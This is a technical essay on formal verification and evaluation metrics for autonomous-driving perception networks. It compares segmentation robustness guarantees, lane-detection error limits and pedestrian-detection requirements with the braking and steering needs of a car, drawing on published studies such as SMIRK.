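Robust IoU gives small classes more weight. If the image contains one pedestrian and the network loses them, the IoU for "person" falls to 0, and the average over 19 classes falls by about five percentage points. But losing a pedestrian has much less effect when another one stands closer. A pedestrian at 5 m covers 34,000 pixels, so losing a second one at 30 m lowers the IoU for "person" only to 0.97, and the average by 0.14 percentage points.

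One repair is to divide by the size of the object. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, do this for a network that finds kidneys in three-dimensional scans. They call a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) fragile if its class can change, and define

fragility = fragile voxels / voxels that the network assigns to the organ

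In one test they dimmed part of a scan towards its centre, as happens when X-rays pass through the body. The network had assigned 75 voxels to the kidney, and 25 voxels changed class. In a scan of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, that gives a robustness value of 99.92 per cent but a fragility of 0.33. The calculation took 15 hours. In a street scene, engineers would need a separate figure for each person, because in a combined figure the pedestrian at 5 m would again hide the loss of the one at 30 m.

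A property that requires every pixel to keep its label fails for the opposite reason. Where a coat meets the pavement, one pixel covers a bit of both, and the two classes have nearly equal scores, so a slight change in brightness can change the label. At 30 m, one pixel corresponds to 3 cm on the pedestrian, so an outline that moves by a pixel makes no difference to the car. Yet the outermost ring of a box of 57 by 17 pixels contains 144 pixels, about 15 per cent of the box, and a change in the label of any one of them would violate the property.

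### Street scenes under random changes

Hashemi and colleagues computed robustness values for networks of realistic size, including two for street scenes. They accept a weaker guarantee, which is probably approximately correct (PAC) and covers random changes rather than every change.

They run the network on 4,000 random versions of an image, compress the outputs and take the smallest convex region that contains them. They then use another 8,000 versions to measure how far new outputs stray from this region. For each version, they record the largest error over all scores, after scaling each error to that score's usual error. They take the second-largest of these 8,000 numbers as the limit and widen the region by that much. If more than 0.1 per cent of all random versions exceeded the limit, the chance of seeing at most one such case among 8,000 would be below 0.3 per cent. So they can be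 99.7 per cent confident that, in at least 99.9 per cent of random versions, every pixel marked robust keeps its label. As in Liu and colleagues' method for detectors, having more outputs does not weaken the guarantee.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Input size | Guaranteed share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet1 | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 medical scans | UNet2 | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
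| CamVid street scenes | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 1,024 × 2,048 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The confidence is 99.7 per cent in every row. For Cityscapes they used a simpler method with 921 calibration samples and no convex region.

On the first three datasets, they either added noise to the whole image or darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, up to about 41,000 in a CamVid image. They checked one such CamVid case with a million further samples. The outputs fell outside the computed ranges about three times, although the guarantee allows a thousand. The computed ranges were nearly twice as wide as those the samples covered, so some pixels may have been unknown only because these ranges were too wide.

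On Cityscapes they compared their results with two earlier methods based on *randomised smoothing*, which labels each pixel by a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The table shows the percentage of pixels without a guarantee, averaged over 200 images for the new method:

| Radius of the perturbation set | First smoothing method | Improved smoothing method | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
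| 0.17 | 7 | 5 | 0.064 |
| 0.41 | 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
| 0.82 | 39 | 28 | 0.076 |

Hashemi and colleagues point out that their guarantee applies to the original network under uniformly random changes, while smoothing's guarantee covers every change within the radius but applies only to the voting version of the network.

This difference is large here. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the image has 6.3 million colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a random change with a total size of 0.82 alters a typical value by 0.82 / √6,300,000 ≈ 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness step. A deliberate change of the same size could shift a single colour value by 210 steps. The low percentages in the last column therefore mostly reflect how weak the random noise is.

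That 0.064 per cent is still more than the 0.05 per cent that the pedestrian at 30 m occupies. Where the unsettled pixels lie, on a person or along building edges, matters far more than how many there are.

### No obstacle labelled as road

A property closer to the hazard needs a set O of pixels that belong to obstacles in the car's path. A region drawn on the road surface will not do, because the pedestrian's head is above the horizon, where there is no road. It is simpler to take every annotated object that stands in the path and put all its pixels into O. The property is then

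for all x in S(x₀) and all p in O, there is a class k ≠ road with s_k(p) − s_road(p) > 0

Like per-pixel stability, this consists of comparisons between two scores of the same pixel. Only the logic around them changes:

stability fails at p if s_k(p) ≥ s_c(p) for *some* class k ≠ c
the new property fails at p if s_road(p) ≥ s_k(p) for *every* class k ≠ road

Both failures can be written as the lists of alternatives that the contest's tools accept. For the pedestrian at 30 m, the second failure becomes 944 alternatives with 18 comparisons each. The proof often needs fewer comparisons. If "person" always scores higher than "road" at a pixel, that one comparison rules out the failure there, so 944 comparisons can be enough.

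Suppose that at some pixel the score for "person" lies between 4 and 6, the score for "rider" between 5 and 5.5, and the scores for "road" and every other class between 2 and 3.5. The pixel is unknown in the usual sense, because "rider" may score higher than "person". But "person" always scores higher than "road", so the new property holds.

The new property still accepts a pedestrian labelled as sky. This is harmless if the planner stops for everything that is not road, but a planner that stops only for listed obstacle classes needs a stricter condition. Let A be the set of acceptable classes for an object. Then for every class b outside A, some class a in A must score higher. This covers the earlier properties as well, and it shows how to merge harmless confusions:

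| Acceptable classes A | What the property requires | Comparisons per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| person | The exact class | 1 × 18 = 18 |
| person, rider | Any human | 2 × 17 = 34 |
| the 8 classes of people and vehicles | Any road user | 8 × 11 = 88 |
| everything except road | Not road | 18 × 1 = 18 |

Even if the property merges "person" and "rider" into one class, the network still scores them separately. If it gives them 30 per cent each and "road" 40 per cent, the pixel is labelled road, although the two human classes total 60 per cent. Adding their probabilities before choosing the label would correct this, but engineers would have to do this in the car's software as well as in the property.

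The method of Hashemi and colleagues could check all these versions without more samples, because it already computes a range for every score. Limitations of the tools therefore don't explain why the usual summaries are pixel counts over the whole image.

### A tolerance band at the border

One can ignore harmless changes along outlines by removing from O all pixels within a few pixels of the annotated border before verification. This also makes the query smaller.

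The width of the band has to depend on distance. A band of two pixels leaves 53 × 13 = 689 of the 969 pixels in a box of 57 by 17. At 120 m the pedestrian is only about four pixels wide, so the same band leaves no pixels to check and the property holds for any network. Thin parts disappear at shorter distances. At 30 m, a leg 15 cm wide is five pixels across, and the band leaves only one of them.

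The lower border needs a tighter band than the sides. If the planner places the end of the free road at the pedestrian's lowest remaining pixel, losing two rows at the feet moves that end from 30 m to about 31 m, while two columns lost at the side cover only 6 cm.

### Counting and connectivity

Requiring a minimum part of each object to survive is less strict than protecting a fixed set of pixels. The condition might be that no more than half of the pedestrian's pixels become road at the same time, which requires counting pixels. For an object of only 20 pixels, the condition fails if at least 11 of them become road, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 pixels out of 20. For an object of 944 pixels, there are too many combinations to list.

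As in the Carvana benchmark, the remedy is to count inside the network. Let d(p) be the highest non-road score minus the road score, and choose a small margin δ. The layers compute

count = sum over p in O of [ ReLU(d(p)/δ) − ReLU(d(p)/δ − 1) ]

Each term is 0 if the pixel is road, 1 if another class's score exceeds road's by at least δ, and a fraction in between. The sum never exceeds the true number of surviving pixels, so any lower bound proven for the sum also holds for that number. This encoding adds about 1,900 ReLUs for the pedestrian, plus the layers for the maximum, all of which loosen the bounds.

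A pixel count also does not specify which half of the pedestrian remains. If only the upper half remains, the free road appears to extend to 69 m, as it does when a box loses its lower half. To prevent this, the property can require that at least one pixel in the pedestrian's lowest five rows is not labeled road. It then fails only if all 5 × 17 = 85 pixels are labeled road at once, which is a single alternative with 1,530 comparisons. If the planner ignores isolated pixels as noise, the property must require more than one such pixel, which means counting pixels again.

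Connectivity is harder still. A car needs a continuous stretch of road ahead, and a strip of pixels wrongly labelled as pavement could cut it in two and stop the car unnecessarily. The condition "the road pixels connect the car to a point 30 m ahead" is true if any of a huge number of routes through the image is free, and that route may differ between altered images. Layers could check connectivity by spreading a signal between neighbouring pixels, but this takes at least one step per image row, and the bounds get looser with each step.

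The practical substitute is to fix one corridor in advance and require every pixel in it to stay labeled as road. For a path 1.8 m wide from 10 m to 30 m ahead, this requires 18 comparisons for each of about 12,000 pixels. The property does not involve connectivity, but it is too strict because it fails if a single pixel in the middle of the lane changes label.

A corridor guarantee is only meaningful where the road is free, and it protects against needless stops, not collisions. A network that labels everything "road" always keeps the corridor open, so the guarantee has to be paired with the condition on obstacles, just as the property on misses has to be paired with the one on false detections.

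These difficulties arise only when proving that a property holds for every change. For random changes, one can repeatedly run the network and check the finished label map, either by counting the pixels that keep their labels or by searching for a connected route. About 5,800 successes in a row support the same 99.9 per cent figure, with the same confidence, as the method of Hashemi and colleagues.

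Proofs that cover every change are still not feasible for most networks of this size. Hashemi and colleagues tried Alpha-Beta-CROWN and NNV on the lung, OCTA-500 and CamVid networks, and both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 gigabytes. Those queries let many pixel values vary independently, whereas IoUCert's proofs for detectors varied a single quantity, such as brightness, on much smaller images. A brightness query about the 944 pixels of one pedestrian would be the natural counterpart for segmentation.

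## How large may the error in an estimated lane be?

A steering controller needs the car's distance from the middle of its lane and the path of that middle ahead, which a map of road pixels doesn't give directly. Any lasting error in these estimates moves the car sideways. The obvious place to look for a limit on the error is the score researchers already use to compare lane detectors.

### Twenty pixels

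Most of them follow the rules of the TuSimple challenge, a lane detection contest from 2017. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, give the definitions. An annotated lane line is a list of points, one for each sampled row of the image, and

accuracy = rows where the predicted point lies within 20 pixels of the annotated one / all sampled rows

A predicted line counts as correct if its accuracy is above 0.85. If P is the share of predicted lines that are correct and R the share of annotated lines that the detector found, the F1 score is 2PR / (P + R).

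Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified either threshold. For the camera in the earlier examples, 20 pixels correspond to 0.2 m on the road at a distance of 10 m and to 1 m at 50 m. A detector that places every point 20 pixels too far left still has perfect accuracy, yet its error on the road grows in proportion to distance, as if the camera had been turned sideways by 1.1 degrees.

A detector that places the whole line 0.3 m too far left does much worse. The error is 100 pixels at 3 m and 30 pixels at 10 m, and it falls below 20 pixels only beyond 15 m. If the sampled rows are evenly spaced over the 540 rows from the horizon to the bottom of the image, the points beyond 15 m are in only the top 100. The accuracy is therefore about 19 per cent and the line counts as missed, although a car with 0.8 m to spare on each side would stay in its lane.

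A detector can meet the 0.85 threshold with 15 per cent of the rows completely wrong. These could be the 81 rows just below the horizon, which show everything more than 18.5 m away, a distance the car covers in two thirds of a second at 100 km/h.

The accuracy score also gives all lines equal weight, so it is the same whether the software misses the far line of the neighbouring lane or the left line of the car's own lane. Sato and Chen point out that only the second error can harm a lane-centring system. If the software then mistakes the neighbouring lane's far line for the missing left line, the estimated centre of a 3.5 m lane moves 1.75 m to the left, onto the real lane line.

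The 0.85 threshold gives a verifier the same counting problem as segmentation. With a point every 10 rows, a line has 54 points and fails if at least nine are wrong. There are more than five billion ways to choose nine of the 54 points.

### How well the scores track driving

Sato and Chen propose two measures that simulate the driving itself. The first, *end-to-end lateral deviation*, is the car's largest distance from the lane centre over one second:

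max |L_t − C_t|

where L_t is the car's sideways position at time t and C_t that of the lane centre. In each of 20 steps, the detector finds the lane, a controller picks a steering angle, a simple motion model moves the car, and the program warps the recorded video to show the view from the new position.

The second, *per-frame simulated lateral deviation*, is easier to compute because it needs only one image. The car steers by the detected lane for one step and by the true lane centre afterwards. The measure is the largest deviation divided by the number of steps.

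They tested four detectors on 100 one-second clips of real driving whose lane lines they had marked by hand. SCNN labels pixels, UltraFast picks one point per row, PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve, and LaneATT outputs sideways distances from a preset straight line. They also simulated an attack that uses a 36 m long patch on the road, with a dirt-like pattern that makes the estimated lane bend.

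| Detector | Accuracy, normal | Deviation, normal | Accuracy, attack | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet has by far the lowest accuracy on normal roads but keeps the car as close to the centre as the others do, and under attack it deviates least. (That lead depends on the training data. After more training on clips from the same source as the test, PolyLaneNet deviated by 0.54 m under attack and SCNN by 0.52 m.)

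For each detector, they also calculated how each score correlated with the end-to-end deviation across the 100 clips:

| Score | Normal driving | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.65 to −0.57 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| F1 | −0.60 to −0.55 | −0.28 to −0.06 |
| Average error in metres | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Per-frame simulated deviation | 0.38 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

A useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation, because a smaller deviation is better. Sato and Chen instead take the negative correlations in normal driving as a sign that chasing higher accuracy may have made driving worse, which looks like a mistake. If a negative correlation counts as good, accuracy did about as well as their own per-frame measure on normal roads, and slightly better for three of the four detectors. The same mistake affects their attempt to improve the thresholds. They looked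 for the highest signed correlation, so for normal driving they chose thresholds at which the scores track the deviation less closely.

Their criticism holds under attack, where accuracy and F1 are almost useless for predicting where the car goes. The per-frame measure predicts very well in that setting, partly because it uses the same motion model and controller as the measure it predicts. But it would be an awkward property to verify, because the verifier would have to handle the controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step.

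A useful limit on lane error has to apply to the part of the lane that the controller uses. The third row of the table shows that measuring the error in metres instead of pixels is not enough, because an average over all points depends mostly on the distant ones, where the errors are largest and matter least for steering.

### Sharing 0.8 metres

A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has (3.5 − 1.9) / 2 = 0.8 m of room on each side. The error in the lane estimate must be smaller than that because no controller follows its target exactly. If the car also locates itself on a map, errors in the map and in the car's position on it use up more of the room. In the worst case, all these errors are in the same direction and add up. If the controller may stray by 0.25 m and the engineers hold 0.15 m in reserve, 0.4 m remains for all errors in the car's estimated position in the lane, including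 any from the map.

In *LSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) start from the same formula but allow a larger perception error. Their Lane Safety Metric accepts an error in the estimated centreline of up to 80 per cent of the room, which is 0.64 m here. This leaves 0.16 m for the controller and everything else. They use the centreline because errors in the two lane lines can cancel out. If the left line is estimated 0.3 m too far left and the right line 0.3 m too far right, the centre is still correct.

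In tests on simulated motorways, UltraFast's lane estimates were off by about 0.3 m. Its F1 score was about 0.6 on three of the four routes because a point counted as correct only if it was within 0.1 m of the true lane. Its average safety score on those routes was 0.87 to 0.93 out of 1.

They also require the detector to see both lines far enough ahead for the car to stop, plus a margin of 10 per cent:

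1.1 × (speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration))

At 100 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 s and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², this distance is about 60 m. A limit on sideways error needs to be paired with a distance requirement like this one because the limit cannot be applied where the detected line has ended. In one of their examples at this speed, the detector finds one line to 60 m and the other only to 30 m. Its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 75 per cent, but if the lane ended just beyond 30 m, the car would still be travelling at 18 m/s when it got there, despite emergency braking.

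The most careful derivation comes from engineers at Ford. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, take the widest American passenger vehicle, 2.1 m, in a 3.6 m freeway lane, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. Bends cost 3 cm because the vehicle is straight and the lane is not. An error in the estimated heading costs more, since it swings the ends of the vehicle sideways. Their rule of thumb is

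sideways error + vehicle length × heading error (in radians) ≤ available room

For a length of 5.8 m and a heading error of 1.5 degrees, the second term is 0.15 m, so the sideways error may be at most 0.57 m. On local streets, with lanes as narrow as 3 m and tight bends, the room shrinks to 0.33 m. The sideways error must then stay within 0.29 m, even with a heading error of 0.5 degrees.

Meeting these limits is enough to confirm that a car is in its lane, as long as it drives in the middle. Reid and colleagues divide the permitted risk of failure among perception, localization, planning and control, but not the distance. The 0.57 m and the heading error together use up all the available room, so engineers still have to subtract whatever room the controller needs.

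The limit also depends on what the system does and on what lies beyond the line. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) derives limits of 0.33 m and 0.72 m for lane keeping, but 1.38 m and 1.77 m for systems that only need to know which lane they are in. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues for a looser limit towards the outermost line of a highway, where a shoulder separates the lane from any danger. A property would then use two different constants, such as 0.4 m to the left and 0.6 m to the right, which does not make verification harder.

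### Offset, heading and curvature

Near the car, the error in an estimated lane centre has approximately this form:

error at distance d = e + θd + κd²/2

where e is a constant offset, θ an error in heading (in radians) and κ an error in curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend). Here are examples of each, in metres on the road and in pixels in the image:

| Error | At 10 m | At 30 m | At 50 m |
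|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.3 m | 0.30 m (30 px) | 0.30 m (10 px) | 0.30 m (6 px) |
| Heading off by 1° | 0.17 m (17 px) | 0.52 m (17 px) | 0.87 m (17 px) |
| Straight road taken for a bend of 1,000 m radius | 0.05 m (5 px) | 0.45 m (15 px) | 1.25 m (25 px) |

Under the TuSimple rules, the offset makes the line count as missed. The heading error has no effect on accuracy, and the curvature error affects only points beyond 40 m.

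Which of these errors is worst depends on the controller. Suppose the controller always steers towards the estimated lane centre 30 m ahead. If the heading error lasts, the car ends up driving parallel to the lane, 0.52 m from its centre, because only there is the estimated centre straight ahead. The curvature error shifts the car by 0.45 m and the offset by 0.3 m. The 30 m column therefore shows how far from the lane centre the car settles. If the controller aimed 10 m ahead instead, the heading and curvature errors would shift the car far less.

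This leads to a simple property for a network that outputs all three quantities. The distance d is a constant, so for d = 30 the limit on the error is

−0.4 ≤ e + 30θ + 450κ ≤ 0.4

which is linear in the outputs. One distance isn't enough, because an offset of −0.52 m and a heading error of 1 degree cancel out at 30 m but leave an error of −0.35 m at 10 m. Each further distance adds two inequalities.

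### When other code draws the curve

A network that outputs only the car's present offset, like the one in the first section's query, is easier still to specify. If the car is 0.3 m to the right of the centre and the estimate may be off by 0.4 m, the output has to lie between −0.1 and 0.7. The two numbers come directly from the width of the lane and the needs of the controller. The images must include some taken when the car is off-centre, because a network that always outputs zero is right whenever the car is in the middle. The property also doesn't cover the road ahead, so the output may be correct while the car heads straight into a bend.

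Many lane detectors output points or masks instead, and other software turns these into a curve. On a flat road with a level camera, the calculations from points to curve are linear, so engineers can append them to the network as one more layer. Each image row corresponds to a fixed distance, so one pixel in that row spans a fixed number of centimetres (1 cm at 10 m). The lane centre is the average of a point on the left line and a point on the right. A least-squares fit, which finds the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances to the points, is a weighted sum of the points, and the weights depend only on the rows.

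The choices the software makes before the fit are the difficult part. It drops points with low confidence, decides which line each point belongs to, and may discard points that don't fit. Every choice changes the weights. If each of 54 points may be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) possible sets of weights. With masks, the software must also group pixels into lines first. As with NMS for boxes, a proof about the raw output doesn't automatically apply to the curve that the controller receives.

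One solution is to require that every sampled point be present, belong to the right line and stay within a limit for its row. The error of the fitted curve is then at most the sum of these limits, each multiplied by the size of its weight. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because the proof fails if a single distant point is missing, even if the fit could do without it. It also assumes a flat road and a level camera. A network trained to output metres does the conversion itself, so a proof about its output covers whatever it has learned about slopes and camera tilt on the images in question.

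### Brief errors and lasting bias

Suppose the controller closes about 63 per cent of the distance to the estimated lane centre each second. If the estimate is wrong by 2 m for a single frame lasting a twentieth of a second, the car moves about 10 cm before the next frame corrects the estimate. If the estimate stays wrong by 0.9 m, the car moves 0.8 m in 2.2 seconds and reaches the edge of its lane. A limit of 0.8 m on every frame would reject both errors, although only the second takes the car out of its lane.

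In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) count an attack as successful if it moves the car by more than 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds. That distance is enough to touch the line of a 3.6 m lane, and 2.5 seconds is their figure for a driver's average reaction time. Gamerdinger and colleagues ignore an error in the detected lane if it extends over less road than the car covers during its processing delay. This rule removes isolated bad points, but it doesn't distinguish an error in one frame from an error in a hundred frames.

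Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, built duration into a formal proof. Their networks steer a simulated car directly from camera images, so there is no lane estimate to bound, only a steering angle. The car is 2.164 m wide and the lane 3.5 m, which leaves 0.668 m on each side. A steering error Δ (in radians) that lasts T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by approximately

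v²T²Δ / (2L)

At 20 mph, with a wheelbase of 3 m and T = 1.85 s, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 m. The value of T was fitted rather than derived, using the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane on one of two simulated roads. The same value was then used for the other road. The permitted error shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 100 km/h the same formula would allow less than 0.09 degrees.

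They photographed each place along the route twice, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

image(s) = clear image + s × (altered image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

As with brightness, the perturbation has a single dimension, and its range is divided into 16 pieces. For each place along the route, the verifier CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image. The property limits the average of these deviations to 0.84 degrees. An earlier version limited the deviation in the worst single frame, but it rejected networks that drove without trouble.

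The verifier proved the property in five of the twelve combinations of network, road and condition, and the car stayed in its lane in all five. The car left its lane in five of the other seven. In the remaining two, it drove well, but the steering could exceed the limit if the density of the fog or the darkness varied from place to place in the worst possible way, which does not happen in real weather.

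The agreement is encouraging, but two features of the property make it weaker than the derivation suggests. First, it is a stability property, and the proof leaves the full 0.668 m for the disturbance even though, on the second road, the car using the network trained for all conditions already strayed up to 0.40 m from the centre in clear weather. In low sun the property held, and the car strayed as far as the 0.668 m limit.

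Second, the average covers the entire 2.3 km lap, but a car with the maximum permitted error reaches the edge of its lane after about 17 m. If the steering is too far left for 20 m on one bend and too far right for 20 m on another, the errors cancel in the average, although either could take the car out of its lane. An average over a moving window of 1.85 seconds would match the formula better, but it would need many more images, because they checked one place every 1.6 seconds and each window would contain only one or two places.

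### The Audi waypoint network

Proofs about lane keeping from camera images are still rare. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that much of the work on lane tracking and runway landing either replaces the perception network with an approximation or a simpler network, or models how the image forms. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) instead reports on training a camera-based navigation network to satisfy the property.

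One of the earliest attempts on an industrial network dates from 2020. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, examined a network from Audi that computes the next point for the car to drive to and the direction it should face there. The network served as a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. They wanted to prove a property that covers all images of a certain kind, not just the variants of one photograph:

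if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left

The condition on the output, "far to the left", is easy to write as a set of linear inequalities. The condition on the image, that the road bends to the right, is as hard to define over pixels as "the image shows a pedestrian", so a small second network, the *characterizer*, was trained to recognize right-hand bends. Its inputs are the values of neurons in one of the waypoint network's last layers rather than the image itself. The verifier checks whether any combination of these values makes the characterizer output "bend to the right" while the waypoint network's output is far left. It can ignore all the earlier layers, which makes such a large network manageable.

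If the neurons could take any values, the verifier would find combinations that no road produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's range of values on the training images, which were taken on a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and limited the search to those ranges. The ranges were often too wide for a proof, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. In the car, a monitor has to raise an alarm whenever the values leave these ranges, because the proof doesn't apply outside them.

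Under these conditions they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. Driving straight on is also dangerous. On a bend with a radius of 195 m, the tightest that Reid and colleagues list for freeways, a car that goes straight uses up its 0.8 m margin after 18 m, or 0.8 seconds at 80 km/h. The proved property rules out a gross error but falls far short of ensuring that the car stays in its lane.

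The proof also depends on the characterizer recognizing every right-hand bend, on the road as well as in the training data. Xie and colleagues' specification network needs a similar assumption, but it is trained separately, whereas the characterizer shares nearly all its layers with the network it helps to check. If the early layers fail to detect a faint bend, the characterizer doesn't report it, and the waypoint network may steer wrongly without violating the property. The approach also fails for some conditions. A characterizer trained to recognize traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contain information that the waypoint doesn't need.

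Cheng and colleagues account for an imperfect characterizer with γ, the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on any bends missed in the training data. This probability can be high even when the characterizer misses many bends, because it is calculated over all images. If 1 per cent of images show a strong right-hand bend and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is 0.5 per cent and the guarantee is 99.5 per cent, although the proof covers only half of the bends. The share of bends that the characterizer misses, here 50 per cent, is more informative.

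## Which errors matter for driving, and for how many frames?

A lane estimate can be badly wrong for a twentieth of a second without moving the car far, and similarly brief errors in pedestrian detection can be tolerable. The no-miss property still fails if the detector misses a pedestrian in one altered image, even if it would detect them again in the next. How long the detector can safely miss a pedestrian depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view.

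### Seven metres to spare

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 m ahead and stands still in the lane. The car needs 0.5 s between the first detection and the start of braking, and then slows at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 m

This leaves 7 m, which the car covers in 0.5 s. At ten images per second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first five images and the car still stops in time. After a sixth miss, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h.

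The limit of five misses is a best case. It falls by one if the pedestrian appears just after the camera has taken an image, because the car must wait for the next one, and by another if the planner brakes only after two detections in a row. Speed affects the limit even more. At 40 km/h the car needs 16 m to stop and can still do so in time after 12 misses, whereas at 60 km/h it needs more than 31 m and no detector can prevent the collision.

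Errors in the estimated distance reduce the same 7 m margin. If the planner brakes when the estimate falls to 30 m, the car still stops in time if the true distance is 23 m, so the estimate can be at most 7 m too large. For the camera in the earlier examples, a pedestrian's feet are 65 pixels below the horizon at 23 m and 50 pixels below it at 30 m, so the bottom edge of the box can be up to 15 pixels too high. The pedestrian is 73.9 pixels tall at 23 m, so a box with this maximum error and no other has an IoU of 58.7 / 73.9 ≈ 0.79.

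Every missed image costs 1.4 m and leaves less room for an error in distance:

| Images missed | Distance may be too large by | Bottom edge may be too high by | IoU if nothing else is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 m | 15 px | 0.79 |
| 1 | 5.6 m | 11 px | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4.2 m | 8 px | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.8 m | 5 px | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.4 m | 2 px | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0 m | 0 px | 1.00 |

The requirements "at most five misses" and "at most 7 m of error" would each be correct alone, but a detector could meet both and the car would still hit the pedestrian. Engineers have to take both limits from the same row of the table.

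### Fifty metres, one frame in five, fifty centimetres

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked in this direction at Bosch and the University of York. They start from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derive three requirements for the detector:

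- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector identifies every pedestrian on it or within a metre of it.
- It does not miss any of them in more than 1 in 5 frames.
- It places them within 50 cm of their actual position.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the 50 m on comfortable braking. They assume that the car loses 20 km/h each second on a damp road and conclude that it needs about 50 m to stop from 60 km/h. At that rate it would need only 25 m, because it would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h. It would cover 50 m in three seconds if it didn't brake. The 50 m figure is still usable, because their calculation leaves out reaction time and 20 km/h per second is almost as hard as the emergency braking in the example above. If the car braked half as hard, it would need 50 m.

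The limit on misses is instead based on what the next component can tolerate. The camera takes 30 frames a second, and the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in each one, but the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Braking distance alone would allow far more misses, because at 60 km/h the car takes 45 frames to cover the 25 spare metres. The wording also does not specify how many frames to count over. If the limit applies to any five consecutive frames, the detector can never miss an object twice in a row. If it means a fifth of a longer sequence, the detector could miss a pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames out of 100, during which the car travels 11 m.

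Gauerhof and colleagues support the 50 cm only with their assessment that it provides a sufficient margin. It conflicts with their annotation requirement, which allows a box to be up to 10 per cent larger than the pedestrian in any dimension. With the single camera in the earlier examples, an annotated box that extends 10 per cent too far down makes a pedestrian 50 m away appear about 5 m too close. Their own car has a stereo camera, which does not rely on the box's bottom edge in this way.

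Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of street videos, and it fell well short. Its average miss rate over a range of score thresholds was 29 per cent for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Most pedestrians in these videos are much closer than 50 m. The researchers could not test the limit of 1 in 5 frames because they lacked software to track a pedestrian through the detector's output.

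### SMIRK

Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, adapted these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and did test them, although only in a simulator. SMIRK operates on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the *safety cage*, rejects images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

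Borg and colleagues use the second network because they treat needless braking as a separate hazard. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do nothing when the car brakes needlessly.

The last column gives the results on test images that the developers had not used, with the safety cage switched on:

| Requirement | Origin of the number | Result |
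|---|---|---|
| Correct box for at least 93% within 80 m | Example in a guideline for safety cases | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | An earlier study | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | An earlier study | 0.015% |
| At most 1 miss in 5 images, in 99% of sequences | Gauerhof and colleagues | 97.7% |
| Position within 50 cm, up to 80 m away | Gauerhof and colleagues | Largest error 12.8 cm |

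The four seconds come from an earlier braking system, and Borg and colleagues checked them against braking distances. They do not derive the 80 m, but it is close to the 78 m a car covers in four seconds at 70 km/h.

SMIRK's result of 97.7 per cent is below the required 99 per cent, but Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. They do so because the test plan accepts failures in up to 3 per cent of the sequences instead of 1 per cent.

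Without the safety cage, only 0.13 per cent of the sequences fail. The cage reduces false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, but it raises misses from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses involve pedestrians within 50 m, where braking is most urgent. About 92 per cent of them involve one figure, a male construction worker who does not appear in the training data. The cage is designed to reject what looks unfamiliar, which is presumably why it rejects him.

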